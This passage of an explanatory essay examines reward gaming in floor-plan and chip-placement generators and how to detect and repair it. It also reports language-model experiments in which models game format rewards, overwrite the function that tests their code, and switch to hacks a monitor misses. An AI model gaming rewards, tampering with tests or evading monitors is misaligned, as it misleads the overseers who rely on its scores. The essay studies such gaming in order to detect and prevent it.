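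The floor-plan judge has a similar weakness. Its examples came from real homes and from generators trained to imitate them, so it had probably seen few collapsed flats, if any, and its scores for them would be unreliable. A designer could add deliberately shrunken and distorted plans to the set being rated, then ask architects to rate new plans as the generator changes. Like the volunteers who judged realism, a learned judge that sees only pictures without a scale can't detect uniform shrinking. A program can measure the bathroom's width in metres, so a learned judge works better alongside room-size checks than in place of them.

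## Detecting a gamed reward and repairing it

A measurement, such as a bathroom's width, can be part of the reward or be kept out of training and used to check what the generator has learned. A designer needs to keep some measurements out, because the total reward rises whether the generator is learning to draw better flats or to game the score.

### Six checks

The table lists six checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

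| Check | Would reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot each reward term beside held-out measures | The 47-1-1-1 flat, if one of the measures is per-room area | A windowless kitchen, if no measure covers daylight |
| Look at the highest-scoring layouts | A bedroom 25 metres long and 40 centimetres deep | A uniformly shrunken flat, if the drawing has no scale |
| Examine the distribution of sizes, counts and positions | Shrunken rooms, missing furniture, stacked parts | A bathroom that opens only off the bedroom |
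| Report single-sample results beside best-of-n | Rare tiny flats that the selection rule favours | Tiny flats that appear in every sample |
| Rebuild the measure with independent code | Overlapping rooms that a faulty program counts as connected | The tiny flat, if neither program measures size |
| Ask people who do not know the scores | A kitchen that residents can reach only through a bathroom | A game level that looks playable but isn't |

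### Separating the reward from the test

A 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, shows how misleading a reward can be on its own. The experiment trained the model on 100 school mathematics problems, with a prompt that asked for each final answer inside a pair of tags. One version earned reward only for using the tags, another only for the right number, and another for a mix of the two. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers whose last number is correct.

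| Reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right number only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 30% format, 70% right number | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When format was the only reward, most of the accuracy loss happened in the first 20 steps, when format reached 0.967 and accuracy fell to 0.060. A designer who plotted only the reward would have seen a nearly perfect run. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences in the table mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of nine-tenths of the model's accuracy.

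A single reward curve can also exaggerate a real improvement. In another run, the model earned reward only if the right number was inside the tags. The reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270, which looks like much better arithmetic. But the share of answers with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, so the share of tagged answers that were right rose only from 24 to 30 per cent. About two-thirds of the gain came from using the tags more often.

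A connectivity reward could likewise rise because more plans are readable, so the share of valid plans needs its own curve. Shao counts all the plans a generator returned and separately counts those a program could read and build. Publishing only the second count would make an unreliable generator look better.

For floor plans, the most useful held-out measures are probably the signed area error of each room and the width of its narrowest part. For a chip, the equivalent is the quality of the finished design. FID is a common choice for floor plans, but researchers compute it over the whole test set, so it can't show which plan failed, as *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025) explains. *GSDiff* (2024), a floor-plan generator, reports that FID responds to room type, area, arrangement, wall shape and alignment, so it should change if rooms shrink while the drawings keep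 a fixed scale. Overlap is harder for it to detect because it works on images, and Lara and colleagues warn that image-based measures "functionally ignore structural errors such as overlaps".

People may miss overlapping rooms because of how researchers draw the plans. Jiang and colleagues, for example, render each plan as a picture 256 pixels wide, with coloured rooms and black outlines. If an opaque bedroom covers a third of the kitchen, the picture shows a bedroom beside a smaller kitchen. A program can find the overlap by intersecting the two polygons.

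### Looking at the layouts

Thousands of plans may tie for the highest connectivity score, so looking at the top ten reveals little. It is better to sort the tied plans by a held-out measure, such as the size of the smallest room, and look at the worst ones first. The drawings should use translucent colours and one fixed scale. In a related argument, Shao recommends testing each plan against explicit rules and naming the rule it breaks, because a score that compares plans with a request or a set of real plans can rise while individual plans remain invalid.

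Counts can reveal gaming that a picture of one layout does not, since a single room with little furniture might just be sparse. For example, in *iARCS*, Adhikari, Neupane and colleagues (2026) drew 4,000 scenes per room type from MiDiffusion, a generator of furnished rooms, and kept the ones with the highest reward. The reward favoured rooms without collisions.

| Room type | Objects colliding, all scenes | Objects colliding, kept scenes | Objects per real room | Objects per kept scene |
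|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 52.7% | 26.6% | 5.15 | 4.55 |
| Living room | 65.0% | 56.1% | 12.01 | 7.20 |
| Dining room | 71.3% | 48.8% | 11.12 | 4.41 |

The kept dining rooms have 60 per cent less furniture than real ones, and Adhikari and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in collisions to this. The collision figures alone can therefore overstate how well selection worked.

Selection can also stress-test a reward with little effort. Suppose 1 per cent of a generator's plans are tiny flats with perfect scores. A group of ten plans contains at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred about 63 per cent. If the selection rule favours tiny flats, the held-out measures get worse as the group grows. Any comparison needs single-sample results as a baseline, especially when selection changes the headline result as much as it did for Lara and colleagues.

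Adhikari and colleagues' results contain a case of this. When they applied the same filter to their own trained generator, the share of colliding objects fell from 40.5 to 25.1 per cent in bedrooms, but it rose from 51.3 to 66.6 per cent in dining rooms and rose slightly in living rooms. They write that the filter retains the geometric gains, but on this measure it does so only in bedrooms. One possible reason is that the reward subtracts the depth of each overlap, while the test counts every object that overlaps another, however slightly, so a room with many shallow overlaps does better on the reward than on the test.

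### Independent code and independent people

The mathematics experiment also shows how much a score can depend on the program that computes it. A larger language model identified the answer given in each of 500 responses, and by its count 140 were right. It agreed with a person on 48 of 50 responses, and the two disagreements turned out to be the person's mistakes. Three programs scored the same 500 responses. The one that accepted the right number anywhere in the text marked 192 right, the one that read the last number marked 133 right, and the one that read only the tags marked 46 right.

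The program that read the last number was the most accurate of the three but did not make the best reward. When the model always chose the likeliest next token, it got 23 of 50 test problems right before training on that reward and 16 after. When it sampled its answers, its accuracy rose with training. One run and 50 problems are too few to rank the rewards, but a designer should not assume that a good test will also be a good reward, or that a result holds for every way of choosing tokens.

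For floor plans, independent code should rebuild the room graph from the polygons without reusing any of the reward's code. The result also depends on how the code defines a connection. Jiang and colleagues' program links the exterior door to an extra "outside" node, so a flat with no front door has a missing connection. A program that counts only interior doors would give the same flat a perfect score. Plans that the two programs score differently are good ones to inspect by hand.

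People can catch faults that nobody thought to write a check for, provided they don't know the scores, as in Jiang and colleagues' blind comparison. The question they are asked also matters. Adhikari and colleagues asked 21 people to pick the best 10 of 40 rooms, half generated and half from a collection of professionally designed rooms that met the same request. This tests whether the generated rooms can compete with designed ones, but not whether training made the generator better or worse, because people saw no rooms from before training. For floor plans, I would show a scale bar and ask each person to place a bed and trace the route from the front door to the bathroom. People are more likely to notice a 40-centimetre bedroom when they have to fit something into it.

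### Rewriting the reward between training rounds

Adhikari and colleagues use a language model to change the reward when a check finds a fault. Their system first trains MiDiffusion for 100 rounds on general rewards, such as one for keeping furniture inside the room. A user then requests a particular kind of room, such as a bedroom where no support surface is higher than 1 metre, so that a robot can reach them all. The loop works as follows.

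1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the language model, divides the request into constraints that a program can measure.
2. It writes a Python reward for each constraint, with a success threshold, limits on the reward's size and a few test scenes.
3. The generator trains for ten rounds of 32 scenes.
4. A program scores 1,080 new scenes and 4,042 bedrooms from the training collection, then sends Gemini the success rates, the spread of rewards and the share of scenes near the maximum. Gemini also receives the earlier versions of the reward and their results.
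5. Gemini rewrites the reward or sets an easier intermediate goal, and training resumes.

According to the main text, Gemini also receives top-down views of the rooms (ten, according to an appendix), but according to another appendix it never inspects the scenes directly. This discrepancy matters for detecting reward hacking because a picture might reveal a requirement that the reward leaves out, while statistics about the reward can't.

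Adhikari and colleagues tested which parts of the loop matter, using three requests and three training runs for each version. The table shows the percentage of rooms that met the request.

| Reward | Low surfaces | TV viewable from bed | Study area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the request | 4.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| First reward, never rewritten | 28.4 | 22.7 | 9.6 |
| Rewritten without memory of earlier versions | 35.3 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
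| Final reward, used from the start | 69.1 | 61.8 | 32.2 |
| Full loop | 73.8 | 66.0 | 33.4 |

The last two rows differ by about as much as repeated runs do, so most of the benefit comes from having a better reward, and the loop is valuable for finding one. The loop needs memory to do this well, since rewriting the reward without it helped much less. The whole process took about 41 minutes per request on one old graphics card, including five calls to Gemini.

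But this is evidence that the loop can repair a reward that is hard to learn from, which is a different fault from being easy to game. In one of the paper's examples, the first reward for a bedroom with two night tables required both to stand exactly 1 metre from the bed. Gemini removed that rule and required only one table on each side. In the low-surface task, Gemini began with a limit of 1.5 metres and gradually lowered it to 1 metre. The generator had not found a shortcut in either case.

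The paper includes a safeguard against reward hacking. Training stops if the reward keeps rising while any tracked measure, such as the collision rate, worsens beyond a set tolerance. Adhikari and colleagues call this "our operational test for reward hacking". The rule is sensible and amounts to the first check in the table with an automatic stop. However, they don't report the tolerances, how many runs the rule stopped, or how often the generator gamed its reward with and without the loop. Their experiments don't test their claim that the loop prevents reward hacking.

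The success rates can't settle the question either. The paper acknowledges that the success test uses the same breakdown of the request as the reward, so anything Gemini leaves out is missing from both. For example, a bedroom with fewer shelves could meet the low-surface request more easily, and the paper gives no object counts for these tasks. The other measures look better. In the low-surface task, the share of objects a person could reach rose from 75.4 to 80.4 per cent, but Adhikari and colleagues calculated this only for rooms that had met the request. They say they never train on reachability or walkability, although an appendix lists a reward for connected free floor among the general rewards.

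### Whether a penalty removes a shortcut or moves it

Programming tasks provide better evidence about what happens after a designer discovers a shortcut and penalizes it. In a benchmark from December 2025, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on programming problems with a loophole: it could earn the reward by solving the problem or by replacing the function that tested its code. The model almost never tried the loophole before training, but exploited it in 79 per cent of test problems after 200 steps.

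The benchmark compared two remedies for answers that a monitor flags as hacks. A penalty cancels the reward for solving the problem, while screening leaves the answer out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty cut hacking to about zero and screening cut it to 0.9 per cent. Both models were also better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

Imperfect monitors gave less reliable protection. When random errors reduced the monitor's accuracy to 90 per cent, one of three penalized runs learned to hack, and the average rate was 15 per cent. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A correct solution earned 3 points and readable code another 0.5, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor misses one hack in ten, a hack earns on average

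0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more. If the monitor catches a share p of hacks, a penalty P makes hacking earn less on average only when 3.5 − pP < 0.5, or P > 3/p. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 at 90 per cent detection and 4.29 at 70 per cent. A larger penalty also falls on the honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags. With less accurate monitors, the model generally ended up worse at programming.

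A detector's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it prevented hacking, though. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only about 80 per cent accurate during training, yet penalising the model when the classifier flagged a hack kept the hacking rate at zero.

A larger penalty can't help if the monitor misses one kind of hack every time. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied that case with Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*. Their monitor always caught one of the game's three kinds of hack and never caught the other two. Without a penalty, the model used the detectable hack in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped using that hack completely and used an undetected one in about 26 per cent of answers, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

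So the penalty replaced one shortcut with another that the monitor would have missed. Ward and colleagues simulated a developer who chooses among the trained models by their reward and their detected hacks. Among the models not trained with the paper's own method, the developer would have picked one that hacks in 28 per cent of its answers.

### Training the shortcut into removable parameters

Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, together about 0.7 per cent of the model's size. Answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged answers update only the "forget" set, at double strength. Some updates come from separate programming problems that don't allow these hacks, with the forget set switched off so that the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer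 deletes the forget set and keeps the other.

During training, the full model used the detectable hack in up to 38 per cent of answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget set, the rate for all hacks was 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent before training. The share of problems the model solved also rose by 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. These gains depended on sending the flagged answers to a separate set. When every answer updated both sets, the hacking rate was still about 22 per cent after one was deleted.

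The undetected hacks never became common in this experiment. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already earns its reward from the detectable hack gains little by finding another. This doesn't explain all their results, because in some smaller tasks the model used undetected hacks throughout training and deletion still removed them.

GRAFT can also fail when the model produces only hacks, because it then has no honest answers to learn from. In one small task, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60 per cent of the time. Models often learned the intended task less well with GRAFT than with a penalty. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, and did not measure how common such tasks are. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe the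 evidence as limited to small models and simple monitors. None of the experiments involves layouts.

### Exact checks and fallible judges

Most constraints in a floor plan are easier to monitor than code. A program that calculates a polygon's area catches every flat below 90 per cent of the requested size, so p is 1 and a moderate penalty is enough. More training can't make the calculation less accurate. This assumes that the program is correct and measures the polygons.

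The generator can still switch to another degenerate solution, such as the 47-1-1-1 flat. But that flat breaks a rule the program doesn't measure, and the designer can add an exact check for that rule. Each repair is permanent, although nobody can be sure the list of checks is complete.

A learned judge is less dependable, because training can push the generator towards plans the judge overrates. In the December 2025 benchmark, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the runs in which hacking became established, though there were few such runs. A judge's approval is therefore weaker evidence once the generator has been trained on it.

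Ward and colleagues point out that a developer with several monitors can use some in the reward and others to direct the updates. For a floor-plan generator, I would put the exact geometric checks in the reward, try using the learned judge to direct the updates, and keep a second judge out of training.

After changing the reward, restarting from the reference model is usually better than continuing from the collapsed generator. A generator that draws only tiny flats produces no full-size ones for training to reinforce, as happened when GRAFT's model produced nothing but hacks. Restarting takes little time when reinforcement learning is as short as it was in the floor-plan experiment. The designer also has to replace any held-out measure that is now part of the reward. For example, once the reward includes per-room area, that measure no longer tests the generator independently, and room width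 might replace it.

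## Chip placement: a second test of the same choices

A chip designer also has to fit connected rectangles into a limited space. The large rectangles, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory. The small ones, called standard cells, are logic gates, and a chip can have millions of them. A netlist, the chip's version of the requested room graph, lists which components must connect. A placement program decides where each component goes, and then another program, the router, draws the wires.

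Engineers have optimised placements by computer since the 1960s, so they have long experience of layouts that exploit a score. They also have something close to a true reward, which no program can calculate for a flat. Design software can calculate how fast a finished chip would run and how much power it would use, so researchers can check whether a proxy predicts those results.

### Why the shortest wires come from a pile

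Long wires slow a chip down and use power. Routing takes too long to repeat after every small move, so most placers estimate the length instead. For each net (a group of components that one wire must join), they draw the smallest rectangle around the connection points and add its width to its height. The half-perimeter wirelength is the sum over all nets:

HPWL = Σₑ [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)].

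No rectangle has a negative width or height, so this sum can't go below zero. If nothing is fixed in place, putting every component at the same point makes it zero. This pile gets the best possible score, but nobody can manufacture it. Macros have fixed sizes, so the placer can't shrink them as the floor-plan generator shrank its rooms, but it can stack them. The incentive is also stronger here, because the tiny flat only tied with a sound one, while the pile scores better than any chip a factory could build. Real chips have fixed connections around the edge that pull some components apart, but overlapping neighbouring components can still shorten the wires between them.

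The usual remedy is a penalty on overlap. Take three square blocks, each 2 by 2, in a row. One wire joins the centres of each pair, and neighbouring centres are a distance s apart. The two short wires have length s and the long one has length 2s, so the total is 4s. The cost to minimise is

4s + λ × (overlapping area, added up over the three pairs).

When s is 0, each pair shares its full area of 4, so the total overlap is 12. The table shows the cost at three spacings for three values of λ.

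| Spacing | Wirelength | Overlap | Cost, λ = 0.4 | Cost, λ = 0.75 | Cost, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stacked) | 0 | 12 | **4.8** | 9 | 14.4 |
| 1 (half overlapped) | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | **7** | 8.8 |
| 2 (touching) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | **8** |

Moving the blocks apart adds wire at a constant rate of 4 per unit of spacing s. It removes overlap at a rate of 8 while all three pairs overlap, then at a rate of 4 once s reaches 1 and the outer blocks no longer overlap each other. Separating the stacked blocks therefore improves the objective only if 8λ is more than 4, and moving them past s = 1 improves it only if 4λ is more than 4. The blocks stay stacked when λ is below 0.5, stop half-overlapped when it is between 0.5 and 1, and separate when it is above 1.

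Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.75 would cut the overlap by two-thirds, but the middle block would still be completely covered, half by each neighbour. Further optimisation at that weight would not uncover it, so a designer who saw only the drop in overlap might wrongly conclude that the penalty was nearly working.

The thresholds also depend on the netlist. If ten wires joined each pair of blocks, the thresholds would be 5 and 10 instead of 0.5 and 1. So a single weight can separate loosely connected blocks but leave tightly connected ones overlapping.

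### Raise the penalty, then clear up

Analytical placers, which move all the components at once by following the slope of a cost function, don't need to find one correct weight λ. They start with a low λ, so that components can pass through one another while the program determines which should be neighbours, and then raise λ. *FFTPL* (2013) multiplies λ by a new factor at every step and stops when no more than 10 per cent of the density is over the limit.

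That leaves some overlap on purpose. A second step, legalisation, removes it, and a third makes small refinements, as *Apollo* (2025) describes for chips that work with light. The legaliser in *Chip Floorplanning Combining Convex and Non-convex Optimization* (2026) separates each overlapping pair of blocks along whichever axis needs the smaller move, which keeps most of the original arrangement. In the three-block example, it would push the half-overlapped blocks out to s = 2. This works well when the overlaps are small and there is free space nearby. *Macro Placement by Wire-Mask-Guided Black-Box Optimization* (2023) warns that many overlaps between macros can survive legalisation.

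Placers trained by reinforcement learning usually add one macro at a time, so they can use an action mask instead. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that without a mask, the agent took a very long time to learn not to overlap macros.

The reward for DeepPR, an early system, covers wirelength and congestion but not overlap (*On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design*, 2021). *Learning to Floorplan like Human Experts via Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, DATE 2024) shows DeepPR's layout for a test circuit called adaptec3, with 19 per cent overlap. A layout from MaskPlace, which masks overlapping positions, has none. Poor training seems a likelier explanation for DeepPR's overlap than reward hacking, because its wires between macros were about three times as long as a human expert's, and an agent that had learned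 to exploit overlap should have had very short ones.

### The reward in Google's placer

The best-known of these systems is Google's, now called AlphaChip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that the system could match or beat human layouts in under six hours.

Their earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), explains why the agent doesn't train on the quality of the finished chip. It describes the output of commercial design software as the true reward, but the software takes many hours per layout and the agent needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At four hours each, 100,000 examples would take one computer about 46 years. The researchers therefore wanted a score that takes a few milliseconds to compute and rises with the true reward.

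The agent places the macros from largest to smallest and receives nothing until the last one is down. A simpler program then spreads out the standard cells in clusters, and the agent gets its reward. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an assessment they have since revised and extended, used this version:

R = −(wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion).

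The quantity in brackets is the proxy cost. Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion estimates how many wires must share the same space. In the preprint, the reward included congestion, and a mask enforced a hard limit on density. The released code also includes density in the reward.

The code also gives a fixed score to any placement the agent can't complete. Cheng and colleagues report that Google lowered this score from −1 to −4. Under the old value, the agent could have scored higher by leaving a placement incomplete than by finishing a poor one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, some of the agent's finished placements had proxy costs as high as 1.28, which gives a reward of −1.28.

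### Does a better proxy cost mean a better chip?

Cheng and colleagues placed three open-source designs in each of three manufacturing technologies, then ran every layout through commercial software to the end of routing. Total negative slack, one of the main measures of speed, is the total lateness across all points where signals miss their deadline, so zero is ideal. The table shows the results for the BlackParrot processor in a 45-nanometre technology, in order of proxy cost.

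| Placer | Proxy cost | Routed wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | −3,013 ns |
| Google's agent, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | −1,487 ns |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | −356 ns |
| Google's agent, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | −1,203 ns |
| RePlAce, an analytical placer | 1.151 | 26.9 m | −868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | −322 ns |

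Simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, had the best proxy cost and by far the worst timing. The human expert's layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost. This is an extreme case. When the same processor was designed for a 7-nanometre technology, simulated annealing again had the best proxy cost, but its timing ranked third out of six.

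The proxy is also poor at ranking layouts from a single placer. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts that Google's agent had made for another processor, Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1, by proxy cost and by final results. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.40 for routed wirelength, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.09 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better timing in about 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

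Repeated training runs on Ariane show the same pattern. Across nine runs, the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds.

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test called ChiPBench. It ran layouts from six AI-based placers through OpenROAD, an open-source design program, and compared the results with those from OpenROAD's own macro placer. In the table, OpenROAD scores 1 on every measure and lower is better. Worst slack is the delay on the latest signal.

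| Placer | Wirelength between macros | Final wirelength | Worst slack | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

Five of the six placement methods shortened the wires between macros, but only AutoDMP also shortened the wires in the finished chip. MaskPlace had the longest macro wires and the best timing of the six. These results are averages over at most eight circuits, because 12 of the benchmark's 20 circuits contain no macros.

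Wang and colleagues report that wirelength between macros barely predicts the final wirelength, because it ignores the standard cells. An estimate made after the standard cells are in place predicts the final wirelength very well, but they found that even the final wirelength predicts timing poorly. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows, and a placer can shorten thousands of wires while lengthening one on that path. On Ariane, AutoDMP produced the shortest wires, the smallest area and the lowest power, but the worst timing. When the design software tried to repair the late signals, it had added fewer buffers, which are small amplifiers that speed up a signal on a long wire.

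The adaptec3 layouts show the first gap clearly. Yan and colleagues found that MaskPlace's wires between macros were 26 per cent shorter than the human expert's, but its total wirelength was 11 per cent longer after a program had added the standard cells. They responded by training a model on pictures of human layouts and adding its score for each new layout to the reward. Compared with MaskPlace, this shortened the total wirelength on three of six circuits and lengthened it on the other three. Human layouts still had the shortest wires on five of the six.

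### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answered an earlier version of the assessment by Cheng and colleagues. They objected that the test had left out pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chips first. For one processor, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained agent reached in 6. They also wrote that the test had used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and had stopped training too early. It had also used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, they wrote, whereas Google's chips are below 7 nanometres.

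These were serious objections, and the revised assessment deals with most of them. It uses the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, about ten times as many collecting programs as before, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and two sets of 7-nanometre tests. Pre-training improved total negative slack in six of the eight tests that both versions of the agent completed. But on the two larger designs, human experts still beat the pre-trained agent on the final measures in five of six tests, although the experts' layouts had a worse proxy cost in all six.

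The comparison with simulated annealing makes Google's agent look better and its reward look worse. Simulated annealing, a much older method, had the better proxy cost, the score the agent was trained on, in six of nine tests. But the pre-trained agent had the better total slack, a measure of timing, in six of nine.

The two sides disagree less about the proxy than the tone of the dispute suggests. Goldie and colleagues accept that it correlates only weakly with the final measures, but point out that the correlation is positive for all of them except area, which they treat as a fixed limit. They argue that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models learn from the noisy task of guessing the next word. They also criticise the choice to study only layouts with a low proxy cost. This is a fair criticism, because a score can separate terrible layouts from decent ones even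 if it fails to rank the decent ones, and a study that leaves out the terrible ones can't show this. However, a trained agent produces mostly decent layouts, so its reward has to be able to rank them.

Google's strongest evidence is its use of AlphaChip in the TPU, the company's AI chip. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive TPU generations included 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts. In a blind study in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final results. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the designs are private. Even taken at face value, these results concern the whole system, including the engineers who decide which layouts to use. They show that an agent with a weak proxy can produce good chips, but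 the proxy could still be a poor guide to which of its layouts is best.

The dispute has also been about conduct. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a review alleging cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues deny this and note that Markov had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024 that upheld the paper. Google says its code is fully open, but Cheng and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that neither the code nor the data was completely available.

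### Training on later stages of the design

Most learned placers still use wirelength because, as *DiversePlace* (2026) explains, measurements from later stages take too much computation to repeat throughout training. A designer can reduce the computation by finding the earliest stage whose measurements predict the final result. Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, did this for ten circuits. They made 20 layouts of each, ran them all through the remaining stages, and checked how well the ranking at each stage matched the final ranking by worst slack.

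| Measurement | Rank correlation with final worst slack | Time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | −0.03 | Under a minute |
| Timing before the clock wires are added | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after the clock wires are added | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after rough routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 hours |

Rough routing gives most of the information in about a twentieth of the time. All 20 layouts of a circuit came from the same competent placer with different settings, so the first row doesn't mean that wirelength is useless for spotting a pile. Rough routing still takes 12 minutes on average, which is far too slow for a reward that a program must calculate hundreds of thousands of times. Chen and Han therefore measured 5,000 layouts once, which took about 63 hours, and trained a neural network to predict the timing of new ones. They added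 its prediction to DREAMPlace's cost function, alongside wirelength and density.

On five circuits outside the training set, the complete method improved worst slack by 22 per cent and total slack by 51 per cent compared with OpenROAD's standard macro placer. DREAMPlace without the prediction made worst slack 61 per cent worse. Three of the five circuits are close relatives of training circuits, and the gains on the other two were smaller, at 15 and 38 per cent. The researchers tuned the weight of the new term on one of the five test circuits, which probably inflates that circuit's result a little.

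The new term can be over-optimised too. On the tuning circuit, raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.01 improved worst slack from 0.92 to 0.82 of the baseline, but at 0.05 it worsened to 0.90. In a separate refinement step, the program moves the macros directly towards better predicted timing. True timing improved for about 20 steps, then got worse after step 22 as the layout became unlike those in the network's training data. Chen and Han run 30 steps and keep the layout with the best predicted timing. That helps if the predicted timing also gets worse, but the selection relies on the same network whose predictions were wrong. Running rough routing on a handful of the saved layouts would take about an hour and provide an independent check.

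*GOALPlace* (2024) also uses finished designs. It measures how densely an optimised, fully routed chip packs its cells and gives the placer those densities as targets, so the placer leaves room for buffers that later steps will need.

A reward can also be learned from expert layouts, without measuring timing during training. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between learned placers and human experts to the reward. They collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of one circuit and replayed each as a series of moves that each placed one macro. One version of their reward model learned to score the expert's position for a macro above a random legal position. Another used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's whole sequence of moves.

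The first version of the reward almost always picked the expert's move over random alternatives on the circuit it was trained on. But an agent trained with it produced worse routing and timing on Ariane than an agent trained with the second, less accurate version. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The accuracy test was also fairly easy, because most random positions for a macro are obviously bad, and an agent in training soon stops choosing those. On unfamiliar circuits, the second version did better on nearly every measure and cut the share of overcrowded wiring by more than 70 per cent.
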